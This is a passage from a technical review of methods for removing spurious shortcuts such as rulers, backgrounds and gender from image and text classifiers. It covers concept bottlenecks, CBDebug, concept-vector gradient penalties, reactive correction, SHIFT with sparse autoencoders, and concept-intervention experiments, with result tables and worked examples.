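In the earlier clinic example, 90 of the 100 malignant pictures and 10 of the 100 benign ones have a ruler. Half of all the pictures therefore have one, so shuffling gives 50 pictures in each combination on average. For a malignant picture with a ruler, an ideal classifier would give η = 50 / (50 + 90) = 0.36, and the weight is 50 / 90 = 0.56.

| Pictures | Real number | After shuffling | η | Weight | Weighted number |
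|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 90 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign, ruler | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign, no ruler | 90 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 50 |

Before weighting, the rule "a ruler means melanoma" is right 90% of the time. Afterwards it is right 50% of the time, so training no longer rewards it. But the 20 unusual pictures now carry half the total weight, so a wrong diagnosis on one of them affects training as much as nine on ordinary pictures.

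Weights learned in practice are less exact. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, in which 95% of each kind appear against the matching water or land background in training. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that CBDebug learned from one user's feedback. The ideal weights in the table come from the same calculation as in the clinic example.

| Training pictures | Number | Ideal weight | Learned weight |
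|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The ideal weights would put water behind 26% of each kind of bird. The learned weights put it behind about 61% of the waterbirds and 12% of the landbirds. The link between background and bird type is much weaker than before, but a model can still lower its training loss by using it. One likely reason the link remains is that the concept scores detect the background imperfectly.

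The third step, augmentation, alters pictures that follow the shortcut. To find the probability of altering each picture, the program subtracts its weight from the largest weight, scales the results to run from 0 to 1, and usually squares them. In the clinic example, the probability is 1 for malignant pictures with a ruler and benign pictures without one, and 0 for the rest. The program then adds a randomly chosen unwanted concept to each selected picture and leaves its diagnosis unchanged. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches. For a bottleneck with text concepts, it blends the picture with an artificial image of the concept in a three-to-one ratio.

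Pasting a ruler into a picture of a benign mole helps teach the model that rulers don't mean melanoma. But when there is only one cue, combining weighting with augmentation can overcorrect. In the clinic example, half the weighted malignant pictures have a ruler, but all the benign ones do after the pasting, so a ruler becomes a sign of a benign mole. Datasets with an unwanted concept for each class, such as land and water, should be less prone to this.

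The fourth step is to retrain the model on the altered, weighted pictures. This updates the whole network in PIP-Net, so it can learn new prototypes, but only the final layer in a post-hoc bottleneck. The bottleneck model can therefore only learn new weights for its concept scores, and any leakage in those scores remains.

### Six users and two datasets

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark unwanted concepts in PIP-Net and in a post-hoc bottleneck. Each student edited both models on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift where the task is telling cats from dogs and the cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

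The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three training runs for the original models and six user sessions for the edited ones.

| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Deletion only | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
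| Deletion, plain retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 53.3% ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | not applicable | not applicable | 71.6% ± 1.9 | 52.4% ± 1.4 |
| Weighting, no augmentation | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net a little but harmed the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net had learned 100 to 200, but the bottleneck used only about 10 to 30 and relied on the background instead of useful concepts, which would be the second kind of failure.

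This seems to contradict the first MetaShift study, in which users improved a post-hoc bottleneck just by deleting concepts. But those users deleted concepts for one class out of five, and the researchers measured accuracy on that class. On Waterbirds, the students deleted concepts from the entire model, and performance was measured on the group the model handled worst.

Plain retraining brought the cue back in another form. On Waterbirds, the retrained bottleneck's five most important concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the top five were all features of birds, such as "duck-like body". Worst-group accuracy doubled to 51.9%, but guessing would give 50% in a task with two classes. The benefit also depended heavily on the session, with a spread of 16.2 points, and the data do not establish that adding augmentation improved on weighting alone for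 this model.

The results for PIP-Net on Waterbirds are steadier, with a gain of 7.5 points. On MetaShift, CBDebug beat simple deletion by only 2.3 points, less than the spread between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra also tried Learning from Failure, which needs no human feedback and uses the course of training to decide which pictures should count more. It reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, so human feedback had a clear advantage only on Waterbirds.

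ProtoPDebug did no better than the original model here, although it had worked well in Bontempelli and colleagues' own tests. They designed it for a different prototype model and for repeated rounds of feedback, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

Two students edited each trained model, and they did not always choose the same concepts. For PIP-Net, they agreed on average 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for the bottleneck's text concepts, they agreed only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. These disagreements may account for some of the spread in the results.

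### A language model in place of the user

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the bottleneck experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than those available in 2026, as the judge. Their prompt described the task and instructed the model to classify each concept as spurious or not based on whether it was a physical attribute of the object. On average, the model removed more concepts than the students did.

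Automation let them add two datasets. One was CelebA, a set of face photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and the cue was gender. The other was a set of ISIC skin pictures with seven known artefacts, including rulers, dark corners and coloured patches. The first three rows of the table show worst-group accuracy and the last shows AUC, with standard deviations over three runs.

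| Dataset | Original | Deletion only | Plain retraining | Weighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 38.0% ± 5.5 | 61.9% ± 15.8 | 58.3% ± 6.0 |
| MetaShift | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 79.6% ± 12.7 | 83.0% ± 2.2 | 84.1% ± 5.2 | 87.5% ± 2.8 |
| CelebA | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 6.5% ± 9.1 | 22.2% ± 5.9 | 53.3% ± 5.3 | 51.3% ± 3.9 |
| ISIC (AUC) | 39.3% ± 3.7 | 41.7% ± 16.9 | 37.7% ± 5.9 | 52.6% ± 5.2 | 58.0% ± 11.6 |

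On Waterbirds, the model misclassified almost every picture in its worst group after deletion. CBDebug improved on the original model in all four datasets, most on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points. But average accuracy on CelebA fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, and the edited model's five main concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house". None of these describes hair, so the model either had found new spurious cues or was using concept scores that measured something other than what their names describe.

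CBDebug raised the AUC on skin lesions from 39.3% to 58.0%, but this does not show that the edited model can recognise melanoma. Chance is 50%, so the original model tended to rank benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones. Reversing its ranking would have given 60.7%, a higher AUC than CBDebug achieved. CBDebug's average also has a standard error of about 6.7 points, based on a standard deviation of 11.6 over three runs, so the true value could easily be 50%. CBDebug does seem to have stopped the cues from systematically misleading the model.

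The concept list was poorly suited to this task. It combined eight clinical signs with general textures such as "bubbly" and "stained", but had no entry for rulers or dark corners, so a judge could reject only concepts that happened to respond to those artefacts. Augmentation may also have been a poor fit for skin pictures, because it blended artificial textures into them. Augmentation without weighting lowered the AUC to 18.6%.

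### Where reweighting cannot help

CBDebug treats a concept as either acceptable or spurious for the whole task, which is a problem when a cue is spurious for only one class. For example, a chest X-ray model might have to report both medical devices and collapsed lungs. A chest drain is proper evidence of a medical device, but it is a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, because doctors insert drains after diagnosing the collapse. CBDebug would remove the drain's link with both labels. ProtoPDebug can forbid a concept for a single class, as can setting individual weights to zero.

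The method also depends on good feedback, as Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge, and on training examples that break the spurious pattern. In the clinic example, the malignant class could be rebalanced because ten malignant pictures had no ruler. In the ISIC pictures that Nauta and colleagues used, no malignant lesion had a coloured patch beside it, so there were no such pictures to give more weight. Someone would have to collect them or make them artificially.

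## Can a network without a concept layer be corrected in the same way?

An ordinary image network has no entry for "ruler" whose weight a person could set to zero, but its layers still carry information about rulers, spread over many internal features. Concept activation vectors, which Yan and colleagues used to build a concept layer for skin pictures, can also locate this information so that someone can edit the network itself.

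### Finding a concept's direction

To find a concept, researchers choose one layer and treat the network as two parts. One part turns a picture x into that layer's features, a(x), and the other, f, turns the features into the output. The concept activation vector, h, should point from the features of pictures without the concept to those of pictures with it. Most researchers get h from a linear classifier, as Yan and colleagues did. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends the simpler calculation of subtracting the average features of the pictures without the concept from the average features of those with it.

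The network's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of its output along that direction:

S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · h

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the internal features instead of the pixels. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.2) and h is (1, 0), the sensitivity S is 0.5, so a step of 0.1 along h raises the output by about 0.05. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of pictures containing the concept for which S is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. The score does not depend on the size of the slope along h, so a network with a tiny positive slope on every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

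### What a badly fitted direction removes

Suppose a layer has only two features. A lesion's irregularity, measured relative to the average, adds the same amount s to both. A ruler adds 2 to the first feature and nothing to the second, so a picture's features are (2 + s, s) with a ruler and (s, s) without one. Irregularity is equally common in pictures with and without a ruler.

The difference between the group averages is (2, 0), which is exactly the change a ruler makes to the features. A linear classifier instead learns the direction (1, −1), because the first feature minus the second is always 2 with a ruler and 0 without. The first feature alone separates the groups badly, since a very irregular lesion also scores high on it.

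A standard way to remove a concept is to shift each picture's features along the direction until they match the average for pictures without the concept:

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

Here v is the direction scaled to length one, and z is the average of the features without the concept, which is (0, 0) in this example.

| Picture | Original features | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (1, −1) |
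|---|---|---|---|
| Average lesion, no ruler | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average lesion, ruler | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Irregular lesion, no ruler | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Irregular lesion, ruler | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |

Removing (1, 0) erases the ruler and leaves the irregularity in the second feature, but removing (1, −1) makes an average lesion with a ruler identical to an irregular lesion without one. The ruler then affects both features, and the second feature, which previously measured irregularity alone, can no longer distinguish it from the ruler.

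The sensitivity formula goes wrong in the same way. An output equal to the sum of the two features rises by 2 when a ruler appears, but its slope along (1, −1) is zero.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) measured this error in real networks. They inserted a cue into pictures, recorded how the features changed, and compared that change with the fitted vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the VGG-16 network, vectors from the averages scored above 0.9 and vectors from classifiers scored below 0.6. Heatmaps mostly failed to reveal this difference, because for three of the four cues they highlighted the cue whichever kind of vector was used.

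Averages are only a partial solution. If lesions photographed with rulers were also more irregular by 0.5 on average, the difference between the groups would be (2.5, 0.5), which includes some irregularity. Pasting the cue into pictures that lack it, and comparing each picture with its own altered copy, avoids most of this problem. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) did this for bright reflections in skin pictures and raised the similarity from 0.47 to 0.62, which is still far from 1.

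Concepts that occur together cause a related problem. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" overlap in networks trained on celebrity photographs, so an edit to one can alter the other. They fitted all the vectors together, penalizing any pair that was not perpendicular. The vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before. However, the penalty changes only the vectors, not the network. If the network does encode beards and neckties in overlapping directions, at least one of the perpendicular vectors must point in the wrong direction.

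The best vector also depends on what it is used for. Pahde and colleagues expect classifier-fitted vectors to work better in a concept bottleneck, which must detect whether a concept is present and can learn new weights for imprecise scores.

### Penalising the slope along the cue

Dreyer and colleagues correct a trained network by training it a little further with an extra loss:

L = (∇f(a(x)) · h)²

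This is the right-reasons loss applied to one internal direction instead of a set of marked pixels. The layers that produce the features stay frozen because training them would move the cue's direction.

They tested the method with four cues, three of which they planted in the training pictures of a single class. They brightened hand x-rays used to estimate a child's bone age. They hid a text message in ISIC skin pictures by changing the least significant bits of the pixel values, which the eye can hardly detect. They added a timestamp to everyday photographs from ImageNet. The fourth cue occurs naturally in the celebrity photographs, where people with collars rarely have blond hair.

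The table gives accuracy for VGG-16. The last four columns give accuracy on test pictures that contain the cue. "Pixel penalty" is the original right-reasons loss, and "projection" is the removal formula from the ruler example.

| Task and cue | Clean pictures, before → after gradient penalty | With cue: uncorrected | Pixel penalty | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brightness | 78.8% → 78.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
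| Skin lesions, hidden message | 76.2% → 74.3% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 68.7% → 68.5% | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour, collar | 93.7% → 93.6% | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 92.6% |

The pixel penalty did not reduce the harm from brightness, which has no location to mask. The gradient penalty almost eliminated that harm, but on skin lesions the hidden message still caused a 17-point drop after the correction.

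Dreyer and colleagues repeated the tests on two other networks. On average across all twelve combinations, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 18.7 points on pictures with the cue and lowered it by 1.8 points on clean pictures. The largest drop on clean pictures was 5.5 points, on skin lesions. They suggest that a cue's direction can overlap with useful features, which the penalty then suppresses too.

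They also report that TCAV scores moved towards 0.5, from 0.84 to 0.49 for VGG-16 on skin lesions. Like the explanations printed by Yan and colleagues' edited model, these scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the penalty directly targets the slope that TCAV measures.

Results were less impressive for cues that occur naturally in medical pictures. Pahde and colleagues used the same penalty against plasters in ISIC pictures, and tested it by pasting plasters into other pictures. A ResNet-18 was right on 79% of the altered pictures both before and after the correction. An EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 82% to 79% on the altered pictures and from 87% to 84% on clean ones. Neither network had relied much on plasters, so the correction could do little to improve their accuracy. In VGG-16, the correction reduced the plaster area's share of the relevance in a heatmap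 from 51% to 31%.

A gradient penalty can apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but ImageNet also has classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", where displayed digits are valid evidence. Removing the timestamp direction for every class lowered accuracy on those classes, while penalising only the slope of the "tench" output did not.

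### Stripes on hurdles and stripes on zebras

Bareeva and colleagues give another example of the same problem. A network may recognise horses by hurdles, because many photographs of horses come from competitions. Hurdles have stripes, so the network's direction for hurdles overlaps with its direction for stripes. Suppressing the hurdle direction in every picture stops the network from using hurdles, but also weakens the stripe feature that distinguishes a zebra from a horse.

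Their answer, reactive correction, leaves the network's weights unchanged and applies the projection only when a condition holds. For example, the network first makes a prediction, and if it is "horse", the program suppresses the hurdle direction and recomputes the output from that layer onwards. The program leaves other predictions, such as "zebra", unchanged. It can also apply the correction when a detector finds the cue in the picture, when the cue contributed to the prediction, or when an expert asks for it.

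In the ISIC pictures, Bareeva and colleagues targeted plasters, skin markings and bright reflections. Some clean pictures with pale skin or white patches scored high on the reflection direction, so suppressing that direction in every picture could remove medical information. The class condition triggered a correction only when the network predicted the benign diagnosis that accompanies a cue, such as an ordinary mole when the cue is a plaster. This suits medicine because the dangerous error is classifying a cancer as harmless because of a plaster.

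The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on test pictures that all had a reflection pasted in.

| Network and pictures | Uncorrected | Always suppress | If class predicted | If cue detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
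| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Suppressing the cues in every picture lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points. The conditional versions avoided most of this loss, but any correction that rarely runs would do the same, so the results on pictures with reflections are more informative. On those pictures, the class condition improved accuracy for all three networks by 8 to 28 points. Requiring both conditions improved ResNet-18 by only 0.2 points. Bareeva and colleagues note that the conditions are sometimes wrong, so the correction does not run when it should.

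In a test with computer-drawn birds, the success of the correction depended on the network. The researchers put a green box in a third of the training pictures of one species and gave those pictures the other species' label. ResNet-18 then classified only 12.1% of birds with a box correctly. Suppressing the box direction in every picture raised this to 100%, but accuracy on birds without a box fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. Suppressing it only when a detector found a box gave 97.0% accuracy with the box and 97.6% without. On the other two networks, neither method corrected the classification of birds with a box.

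### Switching off features that a person has read

All these corrections need someone to name the cue and collect examples of it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person instead inspects the features a network uses and switches off the irrelevant ones. The paper tested SHIFT on a language model because the method depends on a tool that researchers had developed mainly for text.

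That tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few named or nameable parts:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of numbers in the layer, each vᵢ is a learned direction called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the features, so most features are inactive for any given input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the layer has numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and spreading the information over many more features makes each feature easier to interpret.

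SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, using gradients to approximate the effect of setting it to zero.
2. Have a person read the important features, by looking at the texts that activate each one most and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

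The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly and CBDebug would have had no exceptions to reweight. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the person's gender instead of their job. An ideal classifier would score 50% on this measure.

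| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Further training improved every measure, although it could have taught the classifier to rely on gender again, as plain retraining did with backgrounds in Enouen and Galhotra's bird experiment. Switching off 55 neurons instead of features gave only 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the test labels.

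This is strong evidence that a person can remove a cue without any example that breaks the pattern, but weaker evidence that a person can discover an unknown cue. The people who judged the features already knew about the gender cue because they had built it into the task. Gender also leaves obvious traces in text, such as pronouns, so its features are easier to recognise than those for a subtle difference between cameras.

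### How well autoencoder edits hold up

Later work automated SHIFT so that researchers could compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and found that the edits also worked on Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger than the original. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the procedure into a benchmark called spurious correlation removal. It trains a biased classifier, switches off a fixed number of features linked to the cue, and measures how much accuracy on the intended task recovers.

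In most designs, autoencoders with more features scored worse. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits one concept into many narrow features. A feature can also miss some instances of its concept. For example, if a feature for words starting with S responds to 95% of them and other features cover the rest, switching it off would leave the concept intact in 5% of cases.

These benchmark results now look unreliable. David Chanin, who helped create *SAEBench*, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), using artificial data with known true features. When the benchmark switched off ten features, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it switched off 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this benchmark. The audit leaves little basis for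 saying which autoencoder would best remove a cue, but it doesn't undermine the biography experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

The evidence is less encouraging for images than for text. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features in an aircraft classifier one at a time, and the predicted class never changed. The information was spread over several features and parts of the picture. SHIFT may have avoided this problem by switching off 55 features together.

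Switching off several components does not always remove a model's reliance on a cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest x-ray model that could use annotations on the images as a cue. The researchers disabled three attention heads (components that pass information between parts of an image) that they had linked to the annotations. This changed 10% of predictions, but predictions changed at least as often for images without the annotations as for images with them, so the edit did not specifically remove the cue.

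A person's judgement about a feature may also apply only to one autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same image network from different random starts and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched features, depending on the network layer and the number of features. If a hospital replaced its autoencoder, someone would have to judge the features again.

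### What each edit requires

The table compares these edits with deleting a concept from a bottleneck.

| Edit | What someone must know | What someone must label | What else it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a bottleneck concept | Which listed concept is spurious | Examples of every concept on the list | Predictions that have too little other evidence |
| Gradient penalty | The cue | Pictures with and without the cue | Useful features that overlap with its direction |
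| Reactive correction | The cue and when to suppress it | Pictures with and without the cue | The same features, but only when the condition holds |
| SHIFT | How to recognise an irrelevant feature | Nothing beyond the task's own labels | Useful information in the features switched off |

A rough concept vector can reduce the labelling needed for the gradient penalty and reactive correction. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with a few pictures that contain the cue, fit a vector and rank all the other pictures by their score along it. A person checks the highest-ranked pictures, corrects the labels and fits the vector again. The researchers applied this procedure to skin pictures, images of the digestive tract, chest x-rays and heart recordings. SHIFT doesn't need these labels, but someone has to train an autoencoder, which takes a lot of computation,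 and then examine dozens of features by hand.

The damage an edit might do is harder to foresee without a concept layer. In a bottleneck, a user can see that "asymmetry" has a weight of 1.5 and that deleting "ruler" leaves it unchanged. In an ordinary network, the direction for a cue may overlap with features that nobody has named. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues warn that the colour patterns that help identify a melanoma may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, so an edit aimed at one could impair the other. A network may also replace rulers with another cue, as the prototype model replaced branches with the sea. A person could notice that change in the prototype model's list of prototypes, but a network corrected with a gradient penalty has no such list.

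## Does correcting a concept for one patient help, and can it do harm?

Correcting a misread concept affects a single patient, while removing a cue changes the model for every patient. Researchers often treat improved predictions after such corrections as evidence that people can oversee a model. The improvement is weaker evidence that the model is right for the right reasons. Even accurate corrections sometimes make predictions worse.

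### The standard experiment

Koh and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2020. They trained a bottleneck model, then replaced its predicted concepts for each test picture with the annotated values, a few at a time. After each replacement, the label predictor recomputed its answer. Plotting average error or accuracy against the number of replaced concepts gives a correction curve. The annotations stand in for a clinician's corrections, so no clinician takes part in the test.

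On knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On birds, Koh and colleagues replaced related concepts together, such as all the possible wing colours, because a person can determine them all from one look at the bird. Accuracy rose for the models whose two halves were trained separately, but not for the jointly trained one. Corrections to the knee model also helped less when a single linear layer replaced the small network that predicts the grade. The benefit of correcting a concept therefore depends on how the label predictor has learned to use that concept's score.

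### The same test on skin lesions

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, ran a version of this experiment on skin lesions. In their system, MONET, a network that matches pictures with text, scores a list of dermatological concepts. The system writes the concepts that pass a threshold into a prompt, and a language model with no special training for the task answers "melanoma" or "nevus" (an ordinary mole). A clinician could correct the list by editing the text. To simulate this, the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the datasets' annotations.

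The preprint *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) gives the results for two language models and three image collections. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of ordinary moles that were identified correctly. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Language model and concepts | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
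| MMed-Llama 3, predicted | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| MMed-Llama 3, annotated | 75.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B, predicted | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B, annotated | 73.4% | 72.6% | 58.0% |

Every combination improved, by 4.5 to 20.6 points. But when the two language models received the same annotated concepts on HAM10000, Mistral scored 58% and the other model scored 80%. The concepts evidently contained enough information for 80%, so Mistral's remaining errors came largely from how it used them, which correcting a concept can't fix.

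The choice of concepts also mattered. On PH², MMed-Llama 3 reached 78.1% with uncorrected concepts from ExpLICD, a different detector with its own concept list, and 75.3% with the annotated concepts. MONET's list also differed from the datasets' annotations, so part of the gain in the table may come from changing the list rather than correcting errors.

Patrício and colleagues replaced every concept at once and assumed that the clinician always agrees with the annotations. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a clinician checks only two concepts and gets one wrong.

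### A curve can rise while the cue remains

Suppose a model predicts melanoma only when it detects both asymmetry and a ruler. A clinic has pictures of 100 melanomas, all asymmetric, and 90 of the pictures show a ruler. It also has pictures of 100 benign moles, of which 20 are asymmetric and 10 appear with a ruler, independently of each other. The ruler detector is always right, but the asymmetry detector is wrong on 20% of pictures. At a second clinic, the moles are the same but the link with rulers is reversed.

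| Clinic | No correction | Asymmetry corrected | Ruler corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual link with rulers | 84% | 94% | 84% |
| Link reversed | 40% | 46% | 40% |

Correcting asymmetry raises accuracy at both clinics, although the model still misses every melanoma photographed without a ruler. Correcting the ruler score changes nothing because the score is already right. Someone looking only at the curves might conclude that the model depends on asymmetry and not on rulers.

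A real experiment in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern. Models were trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using pictures in which every odd digit was green and the even ones were red or blue. In the test pictures, the even digits were green. The models had concepts for the digit's number and colour.

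The new model in this study arranges its concepts in a graph of causes and effects, and predicts each concept from its causes. An algorithm drafts the graph from the training data, and a language model then sets the direction of uncertain links and deletes those it classifies as spurious. Here, the algorithm linked colour to whether the digit was odd, and the language model removed that link, which the other concept-based models in the comparison kept.

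All the models still learned the colour shortcut and did badly on the test pictures. Correcting the colour made no difference to any of them. De Felice and colleagues say this confirms that the models had learned the bias. A simpler explanation is that the models already detected colour correctly, so the correction left the value unchanged. Correcting the number raised the new model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

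That result shows only that the new model's last step mostly gives the right answer when given the right number. Before the correction, the model failed even though it had no direct link from colour to the label, so colour must have influenced it some other way, most likely through the number detector. Correcting the number bypasses the detector and hides its fault. It also leaves little for the model to do, since anyone who can supply the number already knows whether it is odd.

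Colour may affect even the last step, where the model multiplies each concept by a weight. A separate network chooses the weights for each picture using that picture's features, so colour could influence them without appearing in the graph. This might explain some of the remaining errors.

The graph does help when a person wants to block one concept's influence. In a second experiment, De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring task with face photographs. Attractive applicants counted as "qualified", and only qualified applicants with a pointy nose should be hired. The researchers fixed the value of "qualified", which should stop attractiveness from affecting the hiring decision. In the new model, the effect of attractiveness fell to 0.0%. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear label predictor, it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept there has its own link to the label.

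### Robots with a known rule

When corrections fail on a real dataset, the problem could be in the model, the concept list or the annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task to separate these causes. A model classifies 32-by-32-pixel drawings of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents".

The researchers chose the rule that determines a robot's type. A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows, and every robot then loses another 16.5. Robots with a positive total are nearly always Glorps. The knees are so small in the drawings that the detector identifies them no better than chance.

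The experiment compared two concept lists. The true list has every concept in the rule except elbows, seven in all. The incomplete list imitates what annotators might write down after seeing a limited sample. It replaces "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, but ten shapes appear among the test robots. For the 40% of test robots with a shape not on the list, all six foot concepts are false, so even a perfect annotator cannot record whether the feet are pointy.

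The table shows the accuracy of a standard bottleneck after perfect corrections. The program corrects a robot's concepts only if it estimates a more than 20% chance that the correction would change the prediction.

| Concept list | None corrected | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True list | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |

An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%. With the true list of concepts, the bottleneck model beat that score after a single correction per robot. With the incomplete list, it remained about two points behind even after every listed concept was corrected. At that point it was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others. The rising accuracy curve doesn't show that a concept is missing, so in a clinic, where nobody knows the true rule, the same curve would look like a success.

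Three newer designs pass extra information from the picture to the label predictor, so they could in principle make up for the missing concept. With the incomplete list of concepts, none of them beat the ordinary network even after perfect corrections, and each had a different problem.

The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read their foot shape from these numbers with 99% accuracy, while one trained on familiar robots was 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The numbers therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

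In a probabilistic design, a correction replaces information from the picture with a fixed code for "present" or "absent". When the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two codes are nearly identical, so the correction discards information and adds almost none. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3% after up to three perfect corrections per robot. In an energy-based design, learning the incomplete concepts made the description of the picture less useful even before any correction. The design was eight points more accurate when the researchers trained it without those concepts.

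### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues found that some bottlenecks whose concepts came from automated tools became less accurate whenever someone corrected them. One was trained on pictures labelled by CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. Giving that model the true concept labels reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to guessing.

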